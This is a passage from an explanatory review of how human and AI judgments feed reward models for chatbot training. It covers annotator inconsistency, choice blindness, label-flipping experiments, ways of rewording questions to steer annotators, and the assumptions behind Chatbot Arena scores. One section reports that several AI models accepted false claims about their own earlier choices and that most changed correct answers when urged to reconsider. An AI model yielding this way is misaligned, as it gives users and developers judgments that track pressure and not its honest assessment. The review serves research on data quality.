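However, the argument covers only random errors. Contradictions would also be most common among close pairs if people consistently rewarded rule-following when rating and charm when comparing, because a small change in emphasis is enough to reverse a close preference. In that case, the comparisons that contradict the ratings would all favour the more charming answer.

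Close pairs also matter more in training than in ranking school texts. In best-of-64, one chatbot writes all the candidates, and the reward model must choose among the few it scores highest. If a format consistently favours charming answers slightly, the selected answers will tend to be charming, and a chatbot trained on them will learn to write that way. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will become more important as judges improve and developers use them to distinguish between systems of similar quality.

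## Annotators asked twice and annotators shown the wrong choice

People who label training data rarely see the same pair of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports one of the few direct tests of their consistency, a small retest in which ten people preferred the same answer 68% of the time after three days. They were less consistent when their first preference was slight, choosing the same answer in 17 of 29 repeats (59%), compared with 34 of the other 46 (74%). The researchers then tested their models only on judgments where an annotator had called one answer much better.

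Two explanations fit an agreement rate of 68%. Each person may have a fixed preference about every pair and misreport it one time in five, in which case two reports match with probability .8² + .2² = .68. Or people may have a firm preference about 36% of the pairs and guess on the rest, which gives .36 + .64 × .5 = .68. More labels will recover the preference for every pair if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, nearly two thirds of the labels are guesses that reflect no preference.

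### Non-attitudes and four checks

Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. People with no opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey results can change dramatically when "don't know" is an option, which it isn't for an annotator who has to click A or B.

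Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether labels are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They sort labels into four kinds: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts (where the annotator misread the answer or misunderstood the task) and genuine preferences. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference responds to something in the answers, even if something else would stand out on another occasion. They propose four checks of an annotator's consistency to tell the kinds apart.

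| Check | What the annotator judges again | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same item at another time | A non-attitude |
| Framing | The same item in equivalent words | A constructed preference |
| Order | The same two answers in the opposite order | Little effort, or anchoring |
| Cross-item | Other items that involve the same value | No coherent position, or an unsettled one |

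Each of the first three scores is the share of repeated items on which an annotator gives the same answer. If she chooses between two options, a score near 0.5 is no better than chance. On a 100-point scale, two ratings can count as the same if they are within, say, 15 points of each other. The fourth score is the correlation between her ratings of related items.

The diagnoses in the last column are rough. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same pattern of answers. Someone can also pass every check while judging the wrong thing, for example by always reading "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something closer to "supportive". None of the four checks changes the answer format. Many of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants would have scored perfectly on a temporal check of their choices, because they chose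 the safe bet all eight times, yet they still priced the long shot higher.

### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Few datasets include repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people held with 21 chatbots. Up to four chatbots replied to each opening message, and the person rated each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show the person that number. The highest-rated chatbot then continued the conversation, offering two replies at every turn for the person to rate.

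Ghafouri and colleagues found near-repeats with a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They paired two ratings by the same person when the texts' lists had a similarity of at least 0.9 (1 means identical), and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were 15 or more points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

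Many of those 136 are not repeats in the strict sense. The person's message was identical in 135 of them, but the chatbot's reply was identical in only 65, and a person may have good reason to score two different replies differently. The researchers then narrowed the 65 to the 44 in which the same chatbot had written both replies, and sorted these by hand:

| Kind | Cases | Average gap | Example |
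|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 points | A reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 points | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 points | A reply that only repeated the question, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 points | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

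"Hi there! How can I help you today?" is a good answer to "Hello", and it is hard to think of a preference that would explain scores of 10, 50 and 100 for it. Varying scores for the neutral reply about Kanye West are easier to explain, because a reader could see it as balanced one time and evasive the next.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 about subjective questions, contested values or writing tasks. They take this as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but the pattern largely follows from their method, because they assigned the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. Their classification is a reasonable reading of the 44 inconsistent cases, but it can't show how common each category is because it leaves out everyone who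 rated the same reply consistently.

Kirk and colleagues give a better idea of what is normal, based on 44 other cases (the matching number is a coincidence) in which one person rated the same reply to the same message more than once, usually because two related chatbots had written the same words. The median gap between ratings was 1 point, the average was 5.8, and three quarters of the gaps were no more than 6.25. When different people rated the same reply, their scores were 35.4 points apart on average. But nearly all the repeats by one person were on a single screen, so the small gaps mostly show how precisely people can place a slider and are weak evidence of whether they would give the same rating a week later.

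The same problem affects the 44 inconsistent cases. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings on different occasions, but PRISM showed two replies from the same chatbot side by side at every turn after the first. Some of the cases may therefore be pairs of ratings made on one screen, where a person could have rated the second reply lower because it repeated the first, or left a slider unmoved. The greeting has three ratings, so it must have appeared on at least two screens. But the whole task took 70 minutes on average, whereas Converse's respondents waited months between answers.

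PRISM also deliberately asked people about the same qualities twice. Before the conversations, people rated how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, fluent, creative and so on. After each conversation, they rated how much those qualities had mattered in their choice of chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings, and suggest that the topic, the chatbots or the design of the task could be responsible. Part of the reason may be that most people had said beforehand that factual and fluent answers were very important, with average ratings between 86 and 89, which leaves little variation to correlate with the later ratings.

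### A second figure for PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of the similar pairs they rated. This is hard to reconcile with the overall figure, which is that 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent. According to the appendix, in earlier drafts only 26.55% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistent pair. If that figure describes the 683 pairs, the median annotator's rate would be zero, so the discrepancy can't be explained by a few people contributing a great many consistent pairs.

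The 56.4% seems to come from a much larger pool. In a check on the similarity threshold, the appendix reports 43,933 similar PRISM pairs at the same cut-off of 0.9, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. All but eight of the 1,396 annotators have at least one inconsistent pair. It seems unlikely that nearly everyone asked the same thing twice, but everyone rated several chatbots' replies to a single message. Four replies form six pairs, and Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 such pairs in the opening turns, close to the size of the pool.

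If the larger pool consists mostly of these pairs, a gap of 15 points means that the person liked one chatbot's reply better than another's, which the slider was meant to record, and not that they contradicted themselves. The make-up of the pool is an inference from the counts, but until someone publishes it, the 56.4% can't be used as a rate of self-contradiction. The 19.9% is closer to one, though it too includes pairs of different replies.

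### Rewording a harmful request

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). No request appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked for framing effects by pairing similar requests, with the similarity threshold lowered to 0.7. This produced only seven pairs of requests and 673 pairs of ratings. In 240 of the rating pairs (35.7%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

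The researchers judged, though, that four of the seven pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, the first request asks what makes children under 12 trust someone online, and the second asks the same about 14- to 16-year-olds. For these four pairs, the researchers decided which request was worse and counted a strong inconsistency only if someone rated the other more than 15 points higher. For the three pairs they judged equivalent, they counted gaps of more than 30 points. On this stricter count, 78 of the 673 pairs of ratings (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent.

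The three equivalent pairs are the most useful part of the data:

| Subject of both requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points for the app and for the reactor, but the two cases would affect a reward model differently. For the app, the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so the average over many raters would be about the same with either wording. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and recruiting more raters would only make the estimate of that drop more precise.

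One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The first asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer might see the same sabotage in both, but someone who knows little about reactors could read the second as a different request, about efficiency. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and because there were only three pairs, the result could change considerably if another researcher disagreed about one of them.

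### Are consistent people stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that inconsistent annotators are also more lenient. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and across all raters the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −.65. If this is right, inconsistent raters make safety labels more permissive, and averaging will not remove the bias.

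There is an obvious mechanical explanation. Someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 can never be 15 points apart from herself, so she will look both strict and consistent. The appendix deals with this simple version. For the comparison with severity, the researchers did not use gaps between similar requests. They grouped the requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each person

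inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings of the same size

If an annotator rates everything near the top of the scale, the numerator and denominator both shrink, so the ratio does not necessarily fall.

But the ratio creates another mechanical link, because it compares ratings of different requests. Li and colleagues built their requests to range from harmless to plainly harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Suppose two people each rate five requests about children and five about money. The first finds any question about child safety alarming, so she gives all five of those requests a 90, then rates the money requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second rates both sets 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how bad each request is. Each person would repeat their own ratings exactly if asked again. Yet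 the first person's average ratio is about 0.6 and the second's is about 1.1, while their average harm ratings are 70 and 50. The first looks more consistent and stricter only because she judges by topic.

The link could be reversed for someone who considers a whole topic harmless, so the correlation would be negative overall only if people condemn whole topics more often than they excuse them. That seems likely for themes like child harm. The ratio also seems to depend heavily on the material, since about half of the variation left unexplained by the researchers' statistical model lies between themes and only about a ninth lies between people. The appendix therefore answers the simplest objection but leaves open how much of the −.65 comes from unstable judgment. Asking the same people to rate the same requests again would separate unstable judgment from consistent views about whole topics.

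The headline result about labels also needs a correction. According to the paper's abstract, removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests. In the simulation behind this figure, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The abstract's figure appears to combine these 28 requests, which are just under 18.7% of the total. Removing the less consistent half flipped the label for only 11.3%.

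The 11.3% figure has no baseline from randomly chosen halves of the annotators, which would show how many of the 17 flips are related to consistency. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, with 84% from the middle of the intended harm range, and a borderline label can flip when any group of 50 people replaces the full 100. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

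### Annotators shown the wrong choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would recognise the answer they had just chosen. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset for training helpful and harmless chatbots. After half of the choices, a new page showed one of the two answers under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected.

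People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Of the 50 people, 39 commented on none of their four swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

One of Wu's participants chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking him to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, citing its brightness. Such cases are striking but were not the most common. Wu had several AI models trace each explanation to one of the two answers, then checked their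 work:

| Explanation | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Too vague to trace to either answer | 35.5% |
| Matched the answer the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped answer on the screen | 21.0% |
| Said that the answer was the wrong one | 9.0% |

In about a fifth of the explanations, people therefore gave reasons for an answer they had rejected. In another third, they seem to have remembered something about their original choice and written about that, without objecting to the text they were shown. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since nine people who had not objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

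Wu presents this as a threat to training data, because platforms cannot tell a corrupted label from a sound one. But each swap came after the person had clicked, so it did not alter the recorded label. Someone with a firm preference could still miss the change, because the page did not label the answers A or B or show the other answer for comparison. The experiment shows that people have a weak memory of what they just chose and readily explain a choice they did not make, but not that they would choose differently if asked again. Wu lists retesting as future work.

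If people can give equally fluent reasons for an answer they rejected, their reasons may describe the text on the screen rather than what led to the judgment. This weakens the best evidence that Bansal, Dang and Grover's annotators used different criteria for rating and comparing, which was the reasons they wrote down. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people wrongly believed they had picked a face and then came to prefer it in later choices. A platform that showed annotators an incorrect record of their choices could therefore change the labels they gave next.

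Replacing the annotators with AI models changes the problem but doesn't remove it. Wu told 15 models, since surpassed by newer ones, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Much of the detection relied on the models' own written reasoning, which was still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only a letter, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 51.7% of the false reports, up from 1.5%. The models gave in far more often to open disagreement. When Wu reported their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the median model changed its answer 91% of the time.

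### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu tested how much unreliable labels matter by reversing the labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and training reward models on the result. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. Wu measured pairwise accuracy, which is the share of test pairs where the model scores the chosen answer higher, and the reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers.

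Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for a network with 86 million parameters, and reversing 32.6% halved it for one with 2 billion. Pairwise accuracy hardly changed. For the smaller network, it started at about 67% and fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

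This is what the Bradley-Terry model would lead us to expect. If a share s of labels is reversed at random, an answer that really wins a share p of votes appears to win

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

An answer with a score lead of 3 wins 95% of votes. If 16% of labels are reversed at random, it appears to win 81%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4. Random reversals shrink the gaps between scores, but with enough data they don't change the order as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed.

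A smaller margin is therefore not harmful in itself, since a developer can offset a uniform shrinking of the scores by weakening the penalty for drift. Damage comes from answers that change places because the data are limited, and pairwise accuracy hides much of this. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller network gave a different verdict from the clean model on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because the changes nearly cancelled, with about 6.1% of pairs going from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. (Retraining the network on clean labels might also have changed some verdicts.)

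The three-day retest gives some idea of where real labels might fall on this scale. If people have fixed preferences and misreport them at random, 68% agreement implies an error rate of 20%, and reversing 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. But the HH-RLHF labels were already noisy before any were reversed. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the original annotators only about 63% of the time, and Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time.

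Wu also used the reward models to choose among 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with the model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. Every reward model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This was to be expected, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, even if the scores are meaningless. Wu calls it an illusion of optimisation, and it is still a useful warning to developers who judge progress by the reward model's own scores.

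### Random flips and tilted ones

Random flips are easy to produce and measure, but they are only a stand-in for the effects of context, which push labels in a particular direction. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers when they read both carefully. Reversing a random 25% of all labels would reduce the shorter answer's share to 55%, so it would still win. But if a cramped display led a quarter of the people who prefer the shorter answer to choose the longer one, the shorter answer's share would fall to 45% and it would lose, even though the display changed only 15% of the labels.

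Wu left the test labels unchanged, so any damage to the training labels could show up as lower accuracy. If the test votes came from the same cramped display, a reward model that favoured the longer answer would agree with 55% of them on this pair, the most any model could, but with only 40% of careful readers' votes.

In one experiment, Wu came closer to imitating context effects by choosing which labels to reverse. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what the reward models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Wu suggests that close pairs have a disproportionate influence on what a reward model learns, but did not test this explanation. Brocai and Becker's argument implies that reversing a close pair's label should do little harm, so the result needs repeating. Wu also chose the labels by how close each pair was,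 whereas the cramped display changes votes according to the answers' length. Reversing labels only where the shorter answer had won, in both the training and test sets, would imitate the display better.

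## Changing the question to change the preference

A display that accidentally biases people's choices damages training data, but a developer could also influence choices on purpose, so that they follow the formula the reward model is based on. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with people who judged a delivery van's short journeys on a grid. They wanted to change how people turn their values into choices without changing those values.

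### Two ways to compare paths

When an agent's task has many steps, people usually judge a short stretch of its behaviour, which may end before the task does. They could compare two stretches by the reward each collected, or by how far each fell short of the best the agent could have done.

The partial return of a stretch, R, is the total reward collected during it. Most work on RLHF assumes that people compare partial returns, with R as the score in the Bradley-Terry model.

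Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead. When every action has a predictable result,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

V(start) is the most the agent could earn from the start of the stretch to the end of the task, and V(end) is the most it could earn from the end of the stretch to the end of the task. A stretch without mistakes has a regret of zero. People should tend to choose the stretch with less regret, so the score in the Bradley-Terry model becomes minus the regret.

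Suppose a van is five moves from its destination. Each move costs $1 and arriving pays $50. A cell next to the van, in the wrong direction, has a coin that pays $1 every time the van enters. On path A, the van makes three moves straight towards the destination. On path B, it moves onto the coin, back, and onto the coin again.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected, R | −$3 | −$1 |
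| Most the van can still earn, V(end) | $48 | $44 |
| Regret, with V(start) at $45 | $0 | $2 |

The scores differ by 2 under both formulas, but the partial-return formula predicts that 88% of people will choose path B, while the regret formula predicts that 88% will choose path A.

When outcomes depend on chance, regret depends on how each action's expected result compares with that of the best available action, not on the actual outcome. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it was still a poor decision, so it adds to regret.

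Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rules of the van game and collected 1,812 of their choices. The average penalty per choice was 0.57 under the regret formula, 0.62 under partial return, and 0.69 for a formula that always predicts an even split. The regret formula fit people's choices better, though neither formula predicted individual choices well. When there were few choices to learn from, reward functions learned with the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often. With more data, both formulas led to near-optimal driving.

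The regret formula also has an advantage in theory. If people follow it exactly, unlimited comparisons will identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour. Partial return has no such guarantee, because adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't affect comparisons between stretches of equal length. In the van game, that constant can reverse the goal, since a van that earns $1 for every move, instead of paying $1, does best by never arriving. Comparisons between answers to one prompt leave a similar constant undetermined, but there it is often harmless.

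### Showing, training and rewording

Knox and colleagues suspected that people could judge by either outcomes or decisions, depending on their training or the screen in front of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in three studies. In each, participants first learned the payoffs by driving the van themselves. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to a group steered towards one of the formulas.

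- Showing the quantities. One group saw each path's partial return, another saw its regret (labelled "opportunity cost"), and the control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers.
- Training. The researchers taught one group to calculate partial return and another to calculate what they needed to compare regret. Both groups practised choosing by that quantity, with feedback, before judging 50 new pairs.
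- Rewording. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage regret.

In the first of two follow-ups, people who had trained on the van game judged a spaceship game with different payoffs. In the second, the researchers reworded the question for a van game with tunnels that send the van to a random exit. Regret doesn't account for which exit the van happens to get, so they also tested a third formula, change in expected return, which does. They tried to steer people toward this formula by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

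To test the resulting data, the researchers learned reward functions from different numbers of choices and worked out the best behaviour under each function. They called behaviour near-optimal if its true reward was more than 90% of the way from the reward for random driving to the highest possible reward.

| Study | Formula encouraged | People, steered and control | Choices matching the formula, control | Choices matching the formula, steered | Near-optimal behaviour, compared with control |
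|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | More often |
| Showing | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | More often |
| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Less often |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | More often |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | More often |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | More often |
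| Rewording | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | More often |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | More often |
| Rewording, tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | More often |
| Rewording, tunnels | Regret | 10 and 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

In this proof-of-concept study, showing people the numbers had a large effect, but a developer can do this only if she already knows the reward function she is trying to learn.

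Training is more practical, and it also worked for both formulas in the original game. However, the trained groups answered a different question from the control group. People trained on partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far", which requires a calculation rather than a preference. When the researchers asked them how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the average was only 4.2, so many of them had learned to apply a standard they only partly accepted. People trained on regret gave their own rule an average of 6.3.

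The same group's choices fitted the partial-return formula much better than the control group's, but learning from them with that formula also produced worse driving. The likely reason is the undetermined constant. Few pairs included a path that finished early, and those are the pairs that show whether arriving is better than continuing to move. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early improved the results. Choices can therefore fit the assumed formula and still lack information the learner needs.

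In the spaceship game, training in partial return carried over, but training in regret made no detectable difference to people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people out. The regret group did find it harder to focus, but its average difficulty rating was 2.4 out of 7, close to "very easy". There was also less room for improvement, because 73% of the control group's choices already matched regret. The reward function learned from the regret group's choices still did better than the one learned from the control group's, but it is hard to attribute this to a change in choices that the researchers could not detect.

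The results for rewording are the most relevant to ordinary data collection, but also the least consistent. Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points. Asking about decision-making did not make choices match regret more often, although the average penalty under the regret formula fell very slightly. In the game with tunnels, the decision-making question again produced no clear shift, and the learned reward function beat the control group's only with more data. Asking which path people would prefer "to start with" had a significant effect, but it moved choices towards regret instead of the formula the researchers had intended, which suggests that it is easier to change people's answers than to predict the direction of the change. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the main study by voting among themselves.

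All the results from training and rewording come from groups of nine or ten people. Each person made about 50 choices, and the statistical tests treat each choice as separate evidence, so the tests probably overstate how certain the effects are. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the main rewording study, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The 10-point shift comes from people who understood the payoffs well, and a few of them could account for much of it.

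### A changed preference or a changed answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that each person has a reward function that nobody can observe directly, and that the studies' interventions change only how that person uses it. Some of their evidence supports this. In the three main studies, each formula best fitted the choices of the group steered towards it. If the interventions had only taught people the payoffs better, their choices should have fitted both formulas better. The new questions also didn't remove old considerations, since even people asked about immediate outcomes were still influenced by where each path left the van.

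But in these experiments, the reward function was fixed by design. The researchers told people what every coin and roadblock was worth, and excluded anyone who hadn't learned these values. A contractor judging an AI agent's work has no such list of payoffs. If someone asks her which attempt "reflects better decision-making", the question may give her a standard she did not have before, and her preference may come from applying it.

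In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic take this view of surveys that ask people to put a price on nature. People have strong feelings about such things but no price in mind, so Gregory and colleagues think survey designers should work as architects who build "a defensible expression of value", not as archaeologists who uncover one. A developer who accepted this would have to defend her choice of question, because no wording would simply reveal what people already prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come close to this position when they compare human judgments in RLHF to survey measurements.

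People's answers may also change because their beliefs about the agent change. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out that regret assumes perfect behaviour after the stretch ends, while a person may expect the agent to make mistakes. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it crashing. Both groups then chose between clips of faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. The group that saw the crash favoured caution more (46 people per group, p = 0.015), though neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. A person could reasonably make that adjustment without any change in values. The adjustment could also improve the training data if the video shows how the car really drives, but a misleading selection of clips would use the same effect to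 manipulate people.

Removing the prompt is one way to tell a lasting change in preference from a change in how people express it. Suppose one group spends a week judging decision-making, another spends it judging immediate outcomes, and researchers then ask both which path they prefer. If the wording affected only how they expressed their preferences, the groups should answer alike. If they still differ, the earlier question had a lasting effect. The spaceship experiment doesn't test this, because it changed the game but otherwise kept the training protocol.

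Other researchers have found effects that outlast their cause. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people accept or reject proposed splits of small sums of money. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair splits more often, even when this cost them money. They continued to do so after learning that their decisions no longer trained an AI, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Kool describes this as habit formation, so persistence alone does not show that people had come to value fairness more.

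Economists face the same question about markets. Plott's hypothesis is that experience helps people discover the preferences they already have. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden contrast it with a "shaping" hypothesis, in which preferences adjust to the prices people see. If people were discovering their preferences, groups given different arbitrary price cues should move closer together as they trade. In experiments by Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, cues that carried no information changed what people were willing to pay, and the effects persisted to varying degrees with further trading. Experience may even have strengthened the effects in some circumstances. These results favour shaping, at least in part.

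A return to the old answers would not settle the matter either, since someone who constructs her preferences could construct a new one for the new question. A more informative test would be to estimate a reward function from people's answers about immediate outcomes, then use it with the regret formula to predict their answers about decision-making on new paths. Accurate predictions would suggest that one set of values lies behind both kinds of answer, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because the formula could be wrong even if the values were stable.

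### Matching the formula to the question

The formula should match the question, however this dispute is resolved. Suppose a developer asks which path reflects better decision-making, and 88% of people choose path A, as the regret formula predicts. She knows all the payoffs except the coin's value, c. If she fits the partial-return formula, path A has a return of −3 and path B has a return of −3 + 2c. For 88% to choose A, its return must be 2 higher than B's, so she concludes that c is −1 and that people dislike coins. If she fits the regret formula, path A has no regret and path B has a regret of 4 − 2c. B's regret must then be 2 higher than A's, which gives the correct value of +1.

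Both fits predict the 88% exactly. The mistake would matter on a new map with two equally short routes, one of which passes a coin, because the van with the wrong reward function would avoid the coin.

An agent can still behave well on the original map despite a mismatch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a later proof by Knox and others that fitting partial return to regret-based choices gives each move a score relative to the best one available. An agent that follows these scores can drive well, which may explain why the partial-return formula worked with choices from people trained in regret. But the best move depends on the destination, so the scores can fail if the destination changes, while the true payoffs would still apply.

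Regret is harder to fit because the learner must estimate the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward function. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that accounts for the value of a stretch's final state and action but requires less knowledge of how the environment works. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking more than one question and fitting each set of answers with its own formula. For a lottery, one question could establish that winning is better than losing, and another that buying a ticket is a bad decision.

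The difference between the formulas mostly disappears for a chatbot that gives one complete answer, because there are no later steps to consider. The difference matters again when contractors review part of a long task. For example, one coding agent may have finished several easy features while another spent the same hour fixing the design that the remaining features depend on. If the developer asks only which hour of work is better, some contractors may choose the agent that finished more features and others the agent better placed to finish the rest, and the developer will not know which formula to fit.

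## Chatbot Arena votes and the one-score assumption

The van studies changed the question people answered, whereas Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, keeps the question the same and changes which models are compared. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or calls a tie. A Bradley-Terry fit then gives each model one score, based on the votes from all its pairings. That score can be right for every pairing only if a model's strength does not depend on which model it is paired with.

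### What one score implies

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated the assumption in 1959. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on the other options available. If people pick A twice as often as B when those are the only options, they should still pick A twice as often as B when C is also available.

The axiom also restricts choices between two options. It implies that each option has a fixed strength and that people choose options in proportion to their strengths. The logarithm of an option's strength is its Bradley-Terry score, so the gaps between scores add along a chain. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

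The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that near-identical options break Luce's axiom. In Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer's (2014) version of his example, people choose between a yellow bus, a red bus and a train, and when offered any two, they choose each half the time. The axiom then implies that each will get a third of the choices when all three are available. But someone who prefers the train has no reason to give it up because a second bus is available. More plausibly, the train keeps half the passengers and the buses get a quarter each, so the odds of choosing the train over the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

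Near-copies also violate the one-score assumption when people see only two options at a time. Suppose the red bus is ten cents cheaper than the yellow one. Ten cents hardly matters to someone deciding between a bus and a train, so the red bus might win 51% of choices against the train while the yellow bus wins 50%. If each option had a single score, these results would imply that the red bus beats the yellow one 51% of the time. But almost everyone will take the cheaper of two otherwise identical buses, so no single score for the red bus fits its results against both the train and the yellow bus.

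### Decoys

Adding an inferior near-copy of an option can also make people more likely to choose the original, which marketing researchers call the attraction effect. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) offered people a 73% chance of $197 or a 28% chance of $516. The share choosing the riskier gamble rose from 14% to 28% when the options also included a plainly worse version of it as a decoy, a 23% chance of $507. When a shaded wheel showed the same probabilities without numbers, the decoy had almost no effect, with 24% choosing the riskier gamble without it and 26% with it.

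The attraction effect often fails to appear when people can see or taste the options. Frederick and colleagues found no sign of it in 19 studies with options such as drinks and photographs of hotel rooms. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports that 11 of 91 attempts to produce it worked reliably. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* describes it as robust when options are presented as numbers but rare among people choosing between visual options.

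Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviews 460 tests of such effects and is less pessimistic. Some decoys in the failed studies were repellent, such as a rotten piece of fruit, or hard to recognise as worse, and the choices were hypothetical. In a later experiment, the attraction effect was stronger when people had to pay for what they chose. Even so, chatbot answers are prose and don't give a number for each quality, so decoys are probably a smaller problem for them than the near-copies in Debreu's example.

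### Votes between relatives

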